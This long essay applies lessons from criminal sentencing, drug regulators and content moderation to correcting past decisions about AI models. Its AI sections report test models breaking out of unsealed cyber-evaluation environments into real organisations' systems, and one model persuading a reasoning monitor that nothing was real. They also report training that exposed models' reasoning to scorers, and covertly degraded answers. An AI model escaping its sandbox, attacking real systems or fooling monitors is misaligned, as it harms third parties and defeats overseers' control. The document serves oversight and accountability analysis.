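Because people usually smoke crack and snort powder, there was still some case for treating crack more severely, but nothing in the evidence supported a ratio of 100 to 1. The Commission proposed treating the two equally in 1995, and Congress rejected the proposal. In 2002 the Commission recommended a ratio of no more than 20 to 1. By then, more than four-fifths of the people sentenced under the crack rules were Black, so the delay harmed Black defendants far more than others.

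### How the correction reached old sentences

The Commission could change its own guidelines without a new statute. In 2007 it slightly lowered the recommended sentences for crack, and from March 2008 it let prisoners ask for the same reduction. But judges could not go below the minimum terms that Congress had set.

Congress finally changed the statutory minimums in the Fair Sentencing Act of 2010, which raised the crack thresholds to 28 and 280 grams, cutting the ratio to about 18 to 1. The Act did not apply to people who had already been sentenced. If two people were caught with 10 grams of crack on the same day, one could therefore face a five-year minimum because he was sentenced the day before the Act took effect, while the other, sentenced later, faced none. The Commission again made its matching guideline change retroactive in 2011, but prisoners held by the old statutory minimums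 had to wait for the First Step Act of December 2018.

| Correction | Whom it reached | Sentences reduced | Average reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 guideline change | Prisoners, from March 2008 | 16,511 | About 2 years |
| Fair Sentencing Act 2010 | People sentenced after it took effect | No past sentences | None |
| 2011 guideline change | Prisoners, down to the old statutory minimums | 7,748 | About 2½ years |
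| First Step Act 2018 | Prisoners sentenced under the old thresholds | 2,387 in the first year | About 6 years |

These were sentence reductions, and many of the people who received them still had time left to serve. The largest reductions came last and went to the people who had waited longest.

The 2018 Act also left out some people convicted of dealing very small amounts. Tarahrick Terry had pleaded guilty to possessing just under 4 grams of crack with intent to sell it and was serving more than fifteen years, largely because of his earlier convictions. In 2021 the Supreme Court unanimously refused him a new sentence because the old thresholds had never applied to such a small amount, so the 2010 Act had not changed the penalty for his offence. When legislators limit eligibility to people sentenced under the provision they amended, they can easily miss others whom the same false belief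 affected indirectly.

### Whether early release led to more crime

Judges deciding whether to shorten a sentence under the guideline changes had to consider how dangerous the prisoner was and could also consider his conduct in prison. The Sentencing Commission then followed people who were released early and compared them with similar offenders who had served their full terms because their release dates came before the change. It counted new arrests, new convictions and violations of release conditions.

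| Guideline change | Follow-up | Reoffended after early release | Reoffended after full term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007, crack | 5 years | 43.3% | 47.8% |
| 2011, crack | 3 years | 37.9% | 37.9% |
| 2014, all drugs | 3 years | 27.9% | 30.5% |

The rates for different changes aren't comparable with each other, because the follow-up periods and the offenders differed. The first study covered 848 people released early and 484 who had served their full terms. The difference between the two groups, with a 95% confidence interval, is:

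(43.3% − 47.8%) ± 1.96 × √(0.433 × 0.567 ÷ 848 + 0.478 × 0.522 ÷ 484) ≈ −4.5 ± 5.6 percentage points

The reoffending rate among people released early may have been anywhere from 10 percentage points lower to about 1 point higher than among the others. This is good evidence that they were not much more likely to reoffend.

The comparison is weaker evidence about what would happen if a state released everyone, because judges had screened the early group but not the other. If judges kept back the most dangerous applicants, the early group should have done better anyway. But the screening may have mattered less than it seems. Judges refused about a third of the requests after the 2007 change, mostly because the law did not cover the applicant and far less often because of danger.

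The comparison also leaves out crimes that the longer sentence would have prevented by keeping someone in prison. In the Commission's early results from the 2007 change, 30.4% of those released early had reoffended or broken their conditions within two years. The average reduction was also about two years, so many of them would otherwise have been in prison during that time. Much of this was minor, but it is a drawback of early release that supporters should admit. It is a weak argument for keeping a mistaken sentence, because adding two years to anyone's sentence would prevent some crime in the same way.

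The American results also don't show that England can safely release its IPP prisoners. Congress set crack sentences by the weight of the drug, whereas English judges gave IPPs to people they thought dangerous, many of whom had committed rape or serious violence. The best evidence would come from following the people whose sentences the Court of Appeal has quashed and comparing them with people the Parole Board has released. The government should start collecting this evidence now, before it has to decide about the remaining prisoners.

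### Two questions with different burdens of proof

Institutions reviewing detention should ask separately whether the original reason was wrong and whether the person is dangerous now. As the Court of Appeal recognised in Tolbert's case, a prisoner's later crimes don't show that his sentence was justified when it was imposed. Later good behaviour is also poor evidence that the sentence was wrong, since he may have been dangerous then and changed since.

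When a review concerns the original reason for a sentence, the prisoner should only have to show that the mistake applied to his kind of case. Because the state wrote the rule and kept the records, it should then have to prove that he would have received the same sentence without the mistake.

Whether the state must prove that a prisoner is still dangerous should depend on how long the corrected sentence would have been. Suppose a man is serving ten years and the right sentence was six. For the first six years, the state can hold him as punishment for what he did, without proving he is dangerous. After that, the only reason left for holding him is that he may harm someone, so the state should have to prove a serious and specific risk with recent evidence, and show that supervision outside prison would not be enough.

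Almost every IPP prisoner has passed that point, so on this view Parliament should reverse the Parole Board's starting assumption. In 2022 the US Supreme Court held in *Concepcion* that judges applying the First Step Act may consider a prisoner's behaviour since sentencing, good or bad. English courts or the Parole Board could do the same, as long as they give less weight to bad behaviour caused by an indefinite sentence than to violence that would probably have happened anyway.

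The strongest objection to making the state prove danger is that predictions of violence are unreliable, so the state will sometimes fail to prove that a dangerous prisoner is dangerous, and someone will get hurt. But that unreliability is also why the state should not hold hundreds of people on a prediction that they have to disprove. Parliament can reduce the harm by announcing release dates well ahead and paying for housing, treatment and close supervision. These measures will not be enough for a few prisoners. At the end of 2024, 233 people with IPP sentences were in secure hospitals, according to the Prisoners' Advice Service's *HMPPS report reveals recalled IPP prisoners spend significantly longer in prison*. If any are too ill to release, doctors can justify keeping them under mental health law, with regular reviews of their condition, whatever happens to the sentence.

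## Withdrawing past approvals when the old rule was too lax

When the old rule was too lax, the people at risk rarely ask for a review. Unlike a prisoner held under a mistaken rule, who knows that it is hurting him, a patient whose medicine was approved on bad evidence usually doesn't know there is a problem, and may well object if a regulator withdraws the medicine. The institution therefore has to look for the bad approvals itself, and it often has to act before anyone knows which of them did harm.

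### Generic medicines and two laboratories

To sell a generic medicine in the European Union, a company has to show that its version releases the same amount of active substance in the body as the original, a property called bioequivalence. It doesn't have to repeat the original trials. Many companies pay an outside laboratory to run the bioequivalence study.

In 2014 French inspectors found that staff at one of these laboratories, GVK Biosciences in Hyderabad, had manipulated volunteers' heart traces. GaBI Online's *EMA recommends suspending generics from GVK Bio* reports that the trials ran from 2008 to 2014. The traces monitored the volunteers' health and did not measure bioequivalence, so the manipulation did not show that any medicine was faulty. But it was systematic, had gone on for a long time and involved many staff. According to PharmTech, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) therefore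 doubted all the data from the site.

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) reviewed more than 1,000 products, counting each form and strength of a medicine separately. About 300 had enough supporting data from other sources and stayed on the market. In January 2015 the agency recommended suspending the other 700 or so, and a re-examination that ended in May removed only one medicine from the list, according to the agency's *GVK Biosciences*. The agency had no evidence that any of the medicines had harmed patients or failed to work. Countries could keep a medicine on sale if their patients had no adequate alternative, and companies had 12 months to supply new data for the medicines kept on sale this way.

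The EMA handled Synapse Labs, a laboratory in Pune, in much the same way. Inspectors had found irregular study data, poor documentation and inadequate computer systems, according to Walder Wyss' *Synapse Labs Pvt. Ltd* (2024), and Spain's regulator asked for a review in July 2023. The review covered more than 400 products, according to *CHMP confirms Suspension of Marketing Authorizations with Studies of Synapse Labs*. Some had enough other data, and in December 2023 the agency recommended suspending the rest. It confirmed this in March 2024, after taking one product off the list. New products that relied only on Synapse's data could not get approval. Countries could postpone the suspension of critical medicines for up to two years, but the manufacturers had to submit new data within one year, according to *EMA recommends Suspension of Medicines following GCP Inspection of a CRO*.

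### Four steps for a doubtful approval

Both reviews followed the same sequence, which other institutions can copy:

1. Presume that every approval that relied on the faulty evidence is unsupported.
2. Look for other evidence that supports it.
3. Protect people who cannot do without the product.
4. Set a deadline for new evidence.

The EMA suspended hundreds of medicines without evidence that any was unsafe, which is the obvious objection to the first step. Patients had to change brands, which can confuse people who take several pills a day, and manufacturers that had hired the laboratory in good faith lost sales. But the lack of known harm is weak evidence that the medicines were safe. If a generic delivers slightly too little of a drug, the patient's doctor will probably conclude that the illness is getting worse, and nobody will report the medicine.

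Presuming that an approval is unsupported decides who has to produce the evidence, without presuming that the product is dangerous. The manufacturer should produce that evidence because it picked the laboratory and can pay for another study.

The number of approvals to presume unsupported depends on how widespread the fault was. One careless technician might cast doubt on one study, but a practice that many staff followed for years casts doubt on every study from the site, including those in which nobody has found anything wrong.

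The second step, checking for other data before suspending a product, avoids a lot of unnecessary disruption. It allowed almost a third of the GVK products to keep their approval.

The exemption for critical medicines makes sense, even though it leaves the patients with the greatest need on the least certain drugs. These patients would otherwise have no adequate treatment, and an unproven copy of a good drug is usually better than that. The exemption also depends on local supply, so the same pill could be suspended in one country and on sale in another. This is harder to explain to patients than a single European list, but a single list would have caused shortages in some countries or kept doubtful medicines on sale where nobody needed them.

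The deadline matters because a manufacturer that can keep selling has little other reason to pay for a new study. Regulators must decide separately what to do about stock that has already left the factory. In a similar case, the European Medicines Agency's *Synchron Research Service* let each country decide whether to recall affected medicines.

### AI tests that were open to the internet

AI developers test how well their models can break into computer systems to learn what safeguards each model needs before release. They often run these tests with the usual safeguards off, which is acceptable only if the test environment is isolated. In 2026 several developers learned that some of their environments had not been isolated. Irregular, a company that builds such tests, had mistakenly left internet access open, and models under test reached real organisations' systems.

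On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a different test and reached the AI platform Hugging Face. Two days later Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests and began checking its own records for incidents. It searched 141,006 test runs and by 24 July had identified three incidents, the earliest from April, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). On 27 July it told Irregular and began contacting the three organisations. The two it had reached by 30 July, when it published its account, had not noticed anything.

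In August, while collecting records for METR to examine, Anthropic found a set of transcripts that this first search had left out. One of them contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of testing and training. An automated first stage flagged 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic reports that the scan found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

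Finding all four is encouraging but doesn't prove much about the scan. If a scan catches each case with probability d, it will catch four out of four with probability d⁴. A scan that misses a third of all cases would still pass this test about 20% of the time:

(2/3)⁴ ≈ 0.20

The engineers also knew what the four looked like when they designed the scan. A better check would be to plant disguised examples they have never seen and count how many the scan finds.

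Google's Gemini reached three companies' systems in May, during tests by the same supplier. Irregular says it told the developers concerned in late July. Google confirmed the incidents on 18 September, after a Wall Street Journal report, and said it had informed the three companies and the authorities, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*. Meta had disclosed earlier that its model had reached another company's service, but it has published little about how it investigated.

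| | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it learned of the cases | Its own search | Notice from Irregular | Irregular says it gave notice |
| How far back it looked | Earliest case found is from January 2026 | Not public; known cases are from May | Not public |
| Whom it told | Irregular, the affected organisations, METR | The affected companies and the authorities | Not public |
| Time from learning to public disclosure | 6 days for the first three cases | About 7 weeks | About a month or less |
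| What it paused | Cyber tests and some training | Not public | Not public |

Irregular did not know about the open connection until Anthropic's search found it, so Google may have learned of its own cases only because a competitor had searched. The EMA did not rely on luck in this way. It reviewed every product that a suspect laboratory had tested, whichever company sold it. No one had that role for Irregular's clients. Constantin (2026) points out in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that the public first heard of these events as separate failures at separate companies.

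According to Qazinform's *Google says Gemini breached 3 companies during security test*, Google did not announce its cases because it held that Gemini's safety mechanisms had stopped the model, so the behaviour was not misalignment and did not require disclosure. That may be reassuring about Gemini, but it does not address the test environment, which other developers were also using. A better argument for waiting is that early accounts are often wrong. Anthropic said in July that its models appeared to have attacked real systems because they believed they were in a simulation. It withdrew that claim in September, after concluding that the models tended to explain away evidence that the internet was real. A company can avoid most of this problem by reporting within days what happened and waiting to explain why until it has studied the records.

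The sequence used for medicines fits these tests well. Once Anthropic knew that one environment was open, it had to presume that similar ones were open too, unless evidence from the transcripts cleared them. The organisations the models had reached most needed protection, and they could secure their systems only if someone told them.

Anthropic set conditions rather than a date for restarting outside cyber tests. It resumed them after several weeks, and now asks every outside tester to confirm before each test that the environment is sealed and to monitor the model as it works, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Conditions are safer than a date when the activity has already stopped, because delay slows the developer's work but puts nobody else at risk.

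### Checking models that are already on sale

If the only fault was an open connection, the models themselves need no further review, but if the models also acted recklessly, the developer has to ask what it missed when it approved them for release. Google's view is that the open connection was the only fault in its cases. Anthropic leaned towards the same view in July but later found that its pre-release checks had given no warning of behaviour this serious.

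Anthropic then retested its models in a simulation designed to resemble the incidents. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The models did so only after stating, correctly this time, that they were in a simulation, so the rates may not carry over to real systems.

It also checked whether existing safeguards would have stopped the three incidents it had studied in depth. The classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three. But a monitor that reads a model's reasoning missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the monitor accepted the model's argument that nothing was real.

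Anthropic concluded that such behaviour was unlikely in ordinary use, where safeguards also apply, and kept its models available. That reasoning is sound for most customers, but some partners use Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards, and at the end of August Anthropic was still writing the safety practices for them.

The company had also discovered a false premise in a published assessment. Its February 2026 risk report rated the danger that its models would help someone make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons as very low, but did not consider the platforms on which outside contractors rate and test the models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* explains that the filters for dangerous biological requests were off on those platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access. The setting that switched off the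 filters also switched off the logs that would have revealed the problem.

Anthropic had one of its models read everything people had typed during those eleven months. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk:

- 757 came from Anthropic's own teams
- 378 came from exercises in which people deliberately tried to get dangerous answers
- 62 came from neither

Staff read all 62, along with 30 of the 378 chosen at random, and found no clear misuse. The sample of 30 is weak evidence, because even if none of them was misuse, up to about 34 of the 378 could plausibly have been. Anthropic also admits that someone with bad intentions could probably have got a job doing these exercises, so they were a good place to hide misuse. Reading the other 348 would have taken a few people perhaps a week.

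In August Anthropic changed its February rating from very low to low. The change did not undo anything, but it alerted people who had relied on the old rating to the error. Anthropic added that finding this gap made it more likely that there were others it didn't know about. It also raised its current rating for misalignment to low, while saying that its arguments probably still supported very low. Raising a rating because of doubt, before there is proof of danger, is a milder form of the EMA's first step.

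### A mistake in how models were trained

Other premises concern training. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers read it to see what a model is trying to do. During reinforcement learning, a program scores the model's attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. If the program can see the reasoning, the model may learn to write reasoning that scores well but doesn't show what it is doing, so developers try to keep the reasoning hidden from the scoring program.

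In April 2026 Anthropic reported that it had accidentally exposed the reasoning in about 8% of the training episodes for Mythos Preview. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT* reports that the same fault had affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, which were already on sale. An earlier error had also exposed some of Opus 4.6's reasoning. The problem affected later models too, and Webull gives an estimate of at least 2.7% of episodes for Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

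People disagree about how much this matters. One commenter argues that the fault was mostly harmless because it affected only a few areas, such as office tasks, where the score depends on whether the model finished the job. The reply is that scoring programs often also apply general standards of good behaviour, and would mark a model down for writing that it planned to cheat. The critics accept that Anthropic's risk reports did not depend much on being able to read the reasoning, so its ratings might have been the same without the mistake.

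The critics are more persuasive about how easily Anthropic could have found the error. They suggest checking 100 random examples of what the scoring program received. If 8% of them were faulty, the chance of missing the problem would be:

0.92¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0002

The same check would have been almost useless against the earlier error in Opus 4.6, which affected fewer than one episode in 10,000.

Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month that April, flagged more than 10% of those in use and put them back only after fixing them. This protected later models, but little is public about whether Anthropic reassessed Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. METR could correct its time horizons by rerunning a calculation, but a developer can only retrain a model, which is expensive, or test it again in ways that don't rely on its written reasoning. At the least, the developer should add a dated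 correction to each assessment that the error affects. When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February report, it similarly published its original review next to an updated one that took account of planned changes, so readers could see what had changed (METR, 2026).

Even less is known about other developers. The Next Web found that none of Anthropic's rivals had published anything comparable about failures in their own safeguards. Its disclosures therefore make Anthropic look worse than companies that may never have checked, which gives the others a reason to stay quiet.

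### Withdrawing a model or adding safeguards

A developer that loses confidence in a deployed model can switch it off or keep it running with extra safeguards while it gathers evidence. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that the model has a dangerous flaw. A flawed model would do $50 million of harm a month, and withdrawing it would cost its users $2 million a month. The expected monthly cost is:

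- leaving the model as it is: 0.1 × 50 = $5 million
- withdrawing it: $2 million
- adding a safeguard that stops 90% of the harm: 0.1 × 50 × 0.1 = $0.5 million

The safeguard is much the best choice here, and would be better than withdrawal as long as it stopped more than 60% of the harm. But suppose there is a one-in-three chance that it isn't running at all, like the filters on Anthropic's contractor platforms. The expected cost is then:

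5 × (2/3 × 0.1 + 1/3 × 1) = $2 million

That is no better than withdrawal. A developer that has just found a serious mistake in its own checks should be slow to trust its estimate of how well a new safeguard works, particularly if the same team built both. The average also doesn't show how bad the worst outcomes could be. If the flaw could help someone kill thousands of people, even a small chance of that justifies switching the model off.

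The main argument for keeping the model is that users depend on it, and a sudden withdrawal can leave them with nothing, as the forced suspension of Fable 5 did in June. Often the developer can move them to an earlier model instead, but it first has to check that the earlier model doesn't have the same fault. Anthropic's training error affected several models in a row, so moving customers back one version would not have avoided it.

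OpenAI used a version of the EMA's exemption when it tightened security for its Astra models. It kept many training and testing jobs paused until they met the new standard, and moved safety work to the new systems first. Pausing these jobs was easier than withdrawing a product, because they were internal and no customer directly lost anything. Moving safety work first is still a good priority, because a danger could go undetected while that work is paused.

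An AI company also lacks the independence that made the EMA's reviews credible. The EMA had no sales to lose when it suspended a medicine, whereas an AI developer usually approves its own product and loses revenue if it withdraws that approval. Outside review helps. Anthropic has given METR wide access to its records and staff for an investigation lasting at least eight weeks. METR can report what it finds, but Anthropic still makes the decision about each model.

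A year to gather new evidence would be too long for AI models, which developers often replace within months. For most faults, a few weeks with extra safeguards seems reasonable, if someone outside the team has confirmed that the safeguards are running. If the developer can't support the approval by then, it should withdraw the model from everyone except users who have a strong need for it and can operate it safely. Users without the ordinary safeguards, such as Anthropic's Mythos 5 partners, should lose access until the replacement protections are in place.

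## AI companies' past decisions about users

Companies make decisions about individual users far more often than they withdraw a model. They remove a post, suspend an account or weaken an answer, often automatically. Each decision matters so little to the company that it may not keep enough records to review it years later. Social media platforms faced this problem before AI companies did.

### Removals that Facebook could not count

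In 2018, Facebook lost track of an exception that let users discuss a designated person's prison conditions. According to the Oversight Board, the exception remained in a training annex that moderators rarely found in their ordinary work, and nobody had shared it across the team that writes the rules. When a user appealed the removal of a post about Abdullah Öcalan's solitary confinement, a second moderator agreed with the first. An ordinary appeal can catch a moderator's misuse of the instructions, but it is unlikely to catch a fault in the instructions themselves. Facebook's staff found the exception only when they had to justify the removal to the Board.

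The Board asked how many other posts had been treated the same way. Facebook said it was "not technically feasible" to find out. It did not measure error rates for individual rules within its policy on dangerous organisations, or for exceptions that existed only in internal guidance. It had separate error rates for moderators and automated systems but refused to share them.

An exact count may well have been impossible, but Facebook could have learned a lot without one. It knew which policy the moderators had applied and when the exception was missing. If it still had the posts, it could have reviewed a random sample of removals from those three years, or searched them for Öcalan's name. If it had deleted the posts, it should have said so, because the Board could then have recommended keeping removed posts longer.

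The Board also advised Facebook to remove these errors from its classifiers' training data, but Facebook declined. Meta's *Case regarding the support of Abdullah Ӧcalan, founder of the PKK* (2021) explains that moderators answer a series of guiding questions about each post, and that their answers help train the automated systems. The exception was in extra material that helps moderators judge posts accurately, rather than in the questions themselves, so the company concluded that no training data came directly from it.

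The Board was worried about data that moderators produced while the exception was missing, but this reply is about data produced by the exception itself. A moderator who had never seen the exception would have judged that a permitted post broke the rules, and by the company's own account that judgment could train a classifier. The effect may have been tiny if such posts were rare among millions of others, but Facebook couldn't count them, so it is hard to see how it could be sure. The legal database CYRILLA records that the refusal came up again in a later Board case about excessive removals under the same policy, including removals by automated systems.

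### YouTube's way back for banned creators

YouTube had a much easier starting point because it knew which rules it had dropped. In September 2025, lawyers for its parent company, Alphabet, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that creators could return if YouTube had banned them for repeatedly breaking COVID-19 or election rules that no longer applied. In June 2023, YouTube had stopped removing false claims of widespread fraud in past US presidential elections, and in December 2024 it had retired its separate COVID-19 rules. It had therefore left some people banned for more than two years after dropping the rule they broke.

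The scheme opened as a pilot in October 2025 and also accepted some creators banned under rules that still applied. Banned creators could request a new channel one year after their ban. YouTube excluded anyone it had banned for copyright infringement or for breaking its rules on creators' conduct, and anyone who had deleted their own channel. It also considered how serious and persistent the violations had been. Successful applicants started without their old subscribers but could re-upload old videos that the current rules allowed.

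YouTube does not seem to have published how many people applied or returned, so outsiders cannot tell whether the offer reached most of the people it was meant for or only a few well-known ones.

People also disagree about whether the old rules were mistaken or YouTube merely abandoned them. Republicans on the committee treated the offer as an admission of censorship. In their letter, the lawyers said that Biden administration officials had pressed the company to remove COVID-19 videos that broke no rule, and they called such pressure wrong. But they also said YouTube had made and enforced its rules independently, and they did not concede that the rules were mistaken. Critics suspected the company was trying to please a new administration. Within a week of the letter, YouTube agreed to pay $24.5 million to settle a lawsuit by President Trump over his suspension.

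The answer differs for the two rules. When YouTube dropped the election rule, it said that removing these videos could restrict political speech without meaningfully reducing the risk of violence. It also referred to changed circumstances, so the reason for the rule may have been partly wrong from the start and partly outdated. The COVID-19 rules barred claims that contradicted health authorities, so they were wrong wherever those authorities were wrong. In early 2020, the World Health Organization was denying that the virus was airborne, and a rule like this could have penalized someone who correctly said that it was. However, many of the videos that YouTube removed made claims about vaccines that are still false.

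A permanent ban needs a reason that still holds, so YouTube was right to offer banned creators a way back, whichever version of events is true. It owed more to those it had banned for saying something that turned out to be correct. It should have restored their old channels and subscribers instead of making them start again.

### What the ban figures show

AI companies publish much less about their decisions than the largest social platforms do. Anthropic is a partial exception, because it reports how many accounts it bans and how many appeals succeed. Anthropic (2025) covers the second half of 2024, and an August update from Anthropic (2025) covers the first half of 2025. In the second half of 2025, the latest period with published figures, Anthropic received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans. No AI Lockout, a campaign for people who have lost their accounts, cites Anthropic's data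 for a total of 1.45 million bans in that period.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |

In the latest period, users filed about one appeal for every 28 bans. Many of those who did not appeal probably had no case. Anthropic also bans accounts for breaking its rules on supported countries, and someone who opens fake accounts in bulk has little reason to appeal each ban. But nobody can tell from these figures how many of the users who did not appeal had done nothing wrong. If Anthropic wrongly banned 3.3% of these roughly 1.4 million users, that would be about 46,000 people. At a rate of 0.3%, it would be about 4,200.

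Anthropic could narrow this range with little work by reviewing a random sample, as in the earlier example of 40,000 suspended accounts. If it reviewed 1,000 of the 1.45 million bans and found 33 mistakes, it could estimate that it had probably wrongly banned between about 32,000 and 64,000 accounts in six months.

The success rate of appeals is an even worse guide to whether the rules are right. Reviewers apply the current rule, so they will uphold every ban that follows from it, however weak the reason for the rule. A company with a faulty rule could have a success rate close to zero, which would look like proof of accuracy. The sample has the same weakness unless reviewers also note cases in which the rule itself gives a result they cannot defend.

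For comparison, the European Commission reports that social platforms and other online services reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally under EU law. This doesn't show that Anthropic is ten times as accurate, because most of these services judge public posts, while Anthropic's figures cover only bans. Anthropic's reviewers may also be harder to persuade.

OpenAI gives no comparable worldwide totals. Its *Trust & transparency* page gives the number of reports made to the US clearing house for child abuse material in the first half of 2026 (126,597), but not the number of bans, appeals or reversals. OpenAI says a banned user can write to the company, which "may reassess" the case and will reverse its decision if the appeal succeeds.

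OpenAI publishes data tables about its users in the European Union. According to its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, the company records warnings under the heading for suspensions. It also counts each action separately when it takes several over one piece of content. Dividing successful complaints by "suspensions" would therefore give a nearly meaningless number.

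### The right to appeal in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act gives users firmer rights than these voluntary appeals, but the rights depend on what kind of service they use. Any company that stores material for its users has to give reasons when it restricts them. An online platform, which also spreads users' material to the public, has further duties unless it is a small business:

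- Under Article 20 it must accept complaints free of charge for at least six months after a decision, and people must supervise how it decides them.
- Under Article 21 users can take the dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. The body's decision does not bind either side.

Automattic owns both Tumblr, a social network, and WordPress.com, which hosts websites. Its *Transparency Report Update* (2024) explains that the law puts the two services in different categories and that Tumblr is the one that must accept appeals.

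Most conversations with a chatbot are private, so they don't obviously fit the definition of a platform. The clearest fit at OpenAI is its public catalogue of custom chatbots and its developer forum, where users publish for others. OpenAI accepts that users can challenge "certain moderation decisions" under both articles. OpenAI says its report for 2024 also covered ChatGPT accounts it had closed over illegal or forbidden content. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) likewise describes blocked web addresses and action against accounts for the services that the law covers. But reporting a ban does not settle whether the banned person has a legal right to outside review, and that right remains uncertain for someone banned over a private conversation.

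The Commission recently designated ChatGPT's search feature as a very large online search engine, but this does not by itself give a banned ChatGPT user a new appeal, because Articles 20 and 21 apply to platforms and not to search engines. The designation does bring extra duties, such as assessing risks and paying for audits. OpenAI reported about 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, far above the threshold of 45 million, according to Search Engine Journal. Lawyers had debated whether a service that writes answers instead of listing links is a search engine, and Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued that it is.

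Outside review also works less well than its results suggest. Five of the certified bodies have together reported tens of thousands of eligible disputes and decisions, according to the DSA Observatory's *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin, covers six social platforms and no AI service, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). It ruled for users in more than three-quarters of its first 1,500 or so decisions. But about two-thirds of those wins were automatic because the platform had not sent the disputed content, RTÉ reports. When the centre examined the content, it sided with users about half the time.

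The time limit on complaints is the biggest obstacle to correcting past decisions when a rule turns out to be mistaken. Facebook took three years to notice its lost exception, and a user banned in the first year would have missed the deadline long before anyone knew there was a reason to complain. European law requires companies to accept complaints for at least six months, so a company that discovers a faulty rule can voluntarily reopen older decisions. It should start a new six-month period on the day it announces the mistake.

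### Hidden limits on Claude Fable 5

Unlike a ban, some restrictions are hidden from the users they affect. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with one such restriction. When the system detected a request about developing advanced AI models, such as designing specialised chips or the systems used to train the largest models, it deliberately gave a worse answer. It openly sent requests about cyberattacks or dangerous biology to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

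Willison (2026), a programmer who writes a widely read blog, quoted the original description from Anthropic's technical report on the model. It named three methods:

- changing the user's prompt
- adding "steering vectors" to the model's internal calculations, which push its answers in a chosen direction
- attaching a small set of extra trained weights that alter how the model behaves

Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It hasn't said how many requests that was. If Fable 5 answered 50 million requests in two days, the restriction would have weakened about 15,000 of those answers at that rate.

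Anthropic imposed the restriction because helping other developers build powerful models could speed up AI development, including at companies with weaker safeguards. It kept the restriction secret because people can probe a visible safeguard until they find a way around it, so a visible one has to be broader and takes longer to build. A hidden safeguard could be narrow, with very few false alarms, and let Anthropic release the model sooner.

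Researchers objected within hours, and Goldman (2026) quotes several of them in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, called it "appalling" to lose access to the best tools without being told. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy greatly strengthened the claim that companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai pointed out that Anthropic could still use the model for its own AI research. According to Fortune (2026), he suggested that the leading company should instead stop using its best model for this work and let everyone else use it.

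Anthropic backed down the day after the release and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". Users can now see when a flagged request goes to Opus 4.8. Flagged requests made through the developer interface are refused with a reason. The company warned that users might see more false alarms. This was a drawback of the correction, but a researcher who knows that Opus 4.8 wrote the answer can judge it accordingly or use another company's model.

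In its correction, Anthropic ended the secrecy Lambert had complained about but kept the restriction itself. Howard had objected to the restriction, and Willison also wanted Anthropic to drop it entirely.

Anthropic does not seem to have notified the users whose answers it had already weakened. In its announcement, which Willison (2026) reproduces, the company promised that users would see a notice "every time it happens" from then on, but did not mention earlier answers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), as revised on 11 June, says the company replaced the first version of the safeguards but does not describe any attempt to find or warn the affected users.

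Those users can't ask for a review, because a weakened answer looks like an ordinary one. A researcher might have run faulty code from Fable 5 or given up on a good idea because the model made it look unpromising. Under the corrected rule, Opus 4.8 would have answered her, and she would have received a notice saying so. Anthropic therefore owes her that notice, but not the full Fable 5 answer, which it still withholds from everyone.

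Sending these notices should take little work if Anthropic kept a record of which requests it flagged, since most came from a small number of organisations. The usual objection, that a notice would help people learn how to avoid the safeguard, was plausible before 11 June but is weaker now that users can see each time the new safeguard acts and Anthropic no longer uses the old one. The total harm was probably small, because the hidden limits lasted only about two days and the government order of 12 June soon made the whole model unavailable. The short period also makes the affected requests easier to find.

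### How an old rule survives its correction

Anthropic could replace the hidden limits quickly because they acted on the model while it was running. Other rules work their way into training data and are much harder to remove. This can happen in several steps:

1. Moderators label examples as harmful or harmless under the old rule.
2. Engineers train a classifier on those labels.
3. The classifier blocks new requests, and the company stores its verdicts as further examples.
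4. Developers use the labels or the verdicts to train a chat model in what to refuse.
5. The chat model writes examples that developers use to train its successor.

Rewriting the rule changes what moderators do in the first step, but everything they have already labelled stays the same. Suppose a company has 1,000 old labels that wrongly mark a type of medical question as harmful, and receives 100 such questions a month. Its classifier blocks the question if more than half of the stored labels for that type say "harmful". How long the mistake lasts after the company corrects the rule depends on where new labels come from:

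- If moderators label all 100 new questions each month, the correct labels catch up with the wrong ones after 10 months.
- If moderators see only the 5 questions whose users appeal, catching up takes 200 months, or almost 17 years.
- If the company also stores the other 95 blocked questions as "harmful", the wrong labels always make up more than 95% of the total, and the classifier never stops blocking.

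Real classifiers learn from many kinds of examples at once and don't just count labels, so the actual times will differ. But the danger in the third case is realistic, because a company that trains on its own unreviewed decisions will keep confirming them. The company can end the problem at the next round of training by deleting or correcting the 1,000 labels, if it can find them.

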